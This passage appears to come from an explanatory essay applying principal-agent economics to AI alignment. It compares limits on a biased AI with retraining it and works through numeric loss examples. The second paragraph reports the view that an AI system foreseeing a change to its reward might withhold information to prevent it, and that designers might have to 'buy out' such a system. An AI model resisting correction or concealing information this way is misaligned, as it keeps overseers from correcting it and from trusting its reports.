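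Training that corrects a system's bias on average can still be too imprecise. If it leaves a bias that may be upwards or downwards, the designer's loss under full discretion is the square of that bias. This is better than capping a system with a bias of 0.2 only if the remaining bias is below 0.171 in size. A penalty in the objective has a similar weakness, because it causes no loss only as long as the system responds to it as written.

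The agent may also resist changes to its reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield observe that a system which predicts such a change could withhold information to prevent it. They suggest that designers might have to "buy out" a strategic AI, just as a party that wants new terms in an ordinary contract has to pay the other party to give up the old ones. They add that if human intervention is worse for a badly aligned system than for a well-aligned one, a system's willingness to ask for human input would be evidence of its alignment.

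Many principals cannot retrain their agents in any case. Phelps and Ranson (2023), in an abstract posted in reply to Overcoming Bias, note that most people who use a pre-trained language model did not design it. A company that rents such a model is in much the same position as the owner with her manager. It can choose another model or restrict this one, but it can do little to change the model's aims.

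Limits and correction work best together for a designer who can do both, provided the designer loosens the limits as the bias shrinks. If training cuts the bias from 0.2 to 0.1, the best cap rises from 0.8 to 0.9, and the loss under it is 0.009. If the designer leaves the cap at 0.8, the loss is 0.010, the same as with no cap. If a second round of training cut the bias to 0.05, keeping the cap at 0.8 would be worse than having no cap, with a loss of 0.005 instead of 0.0025.
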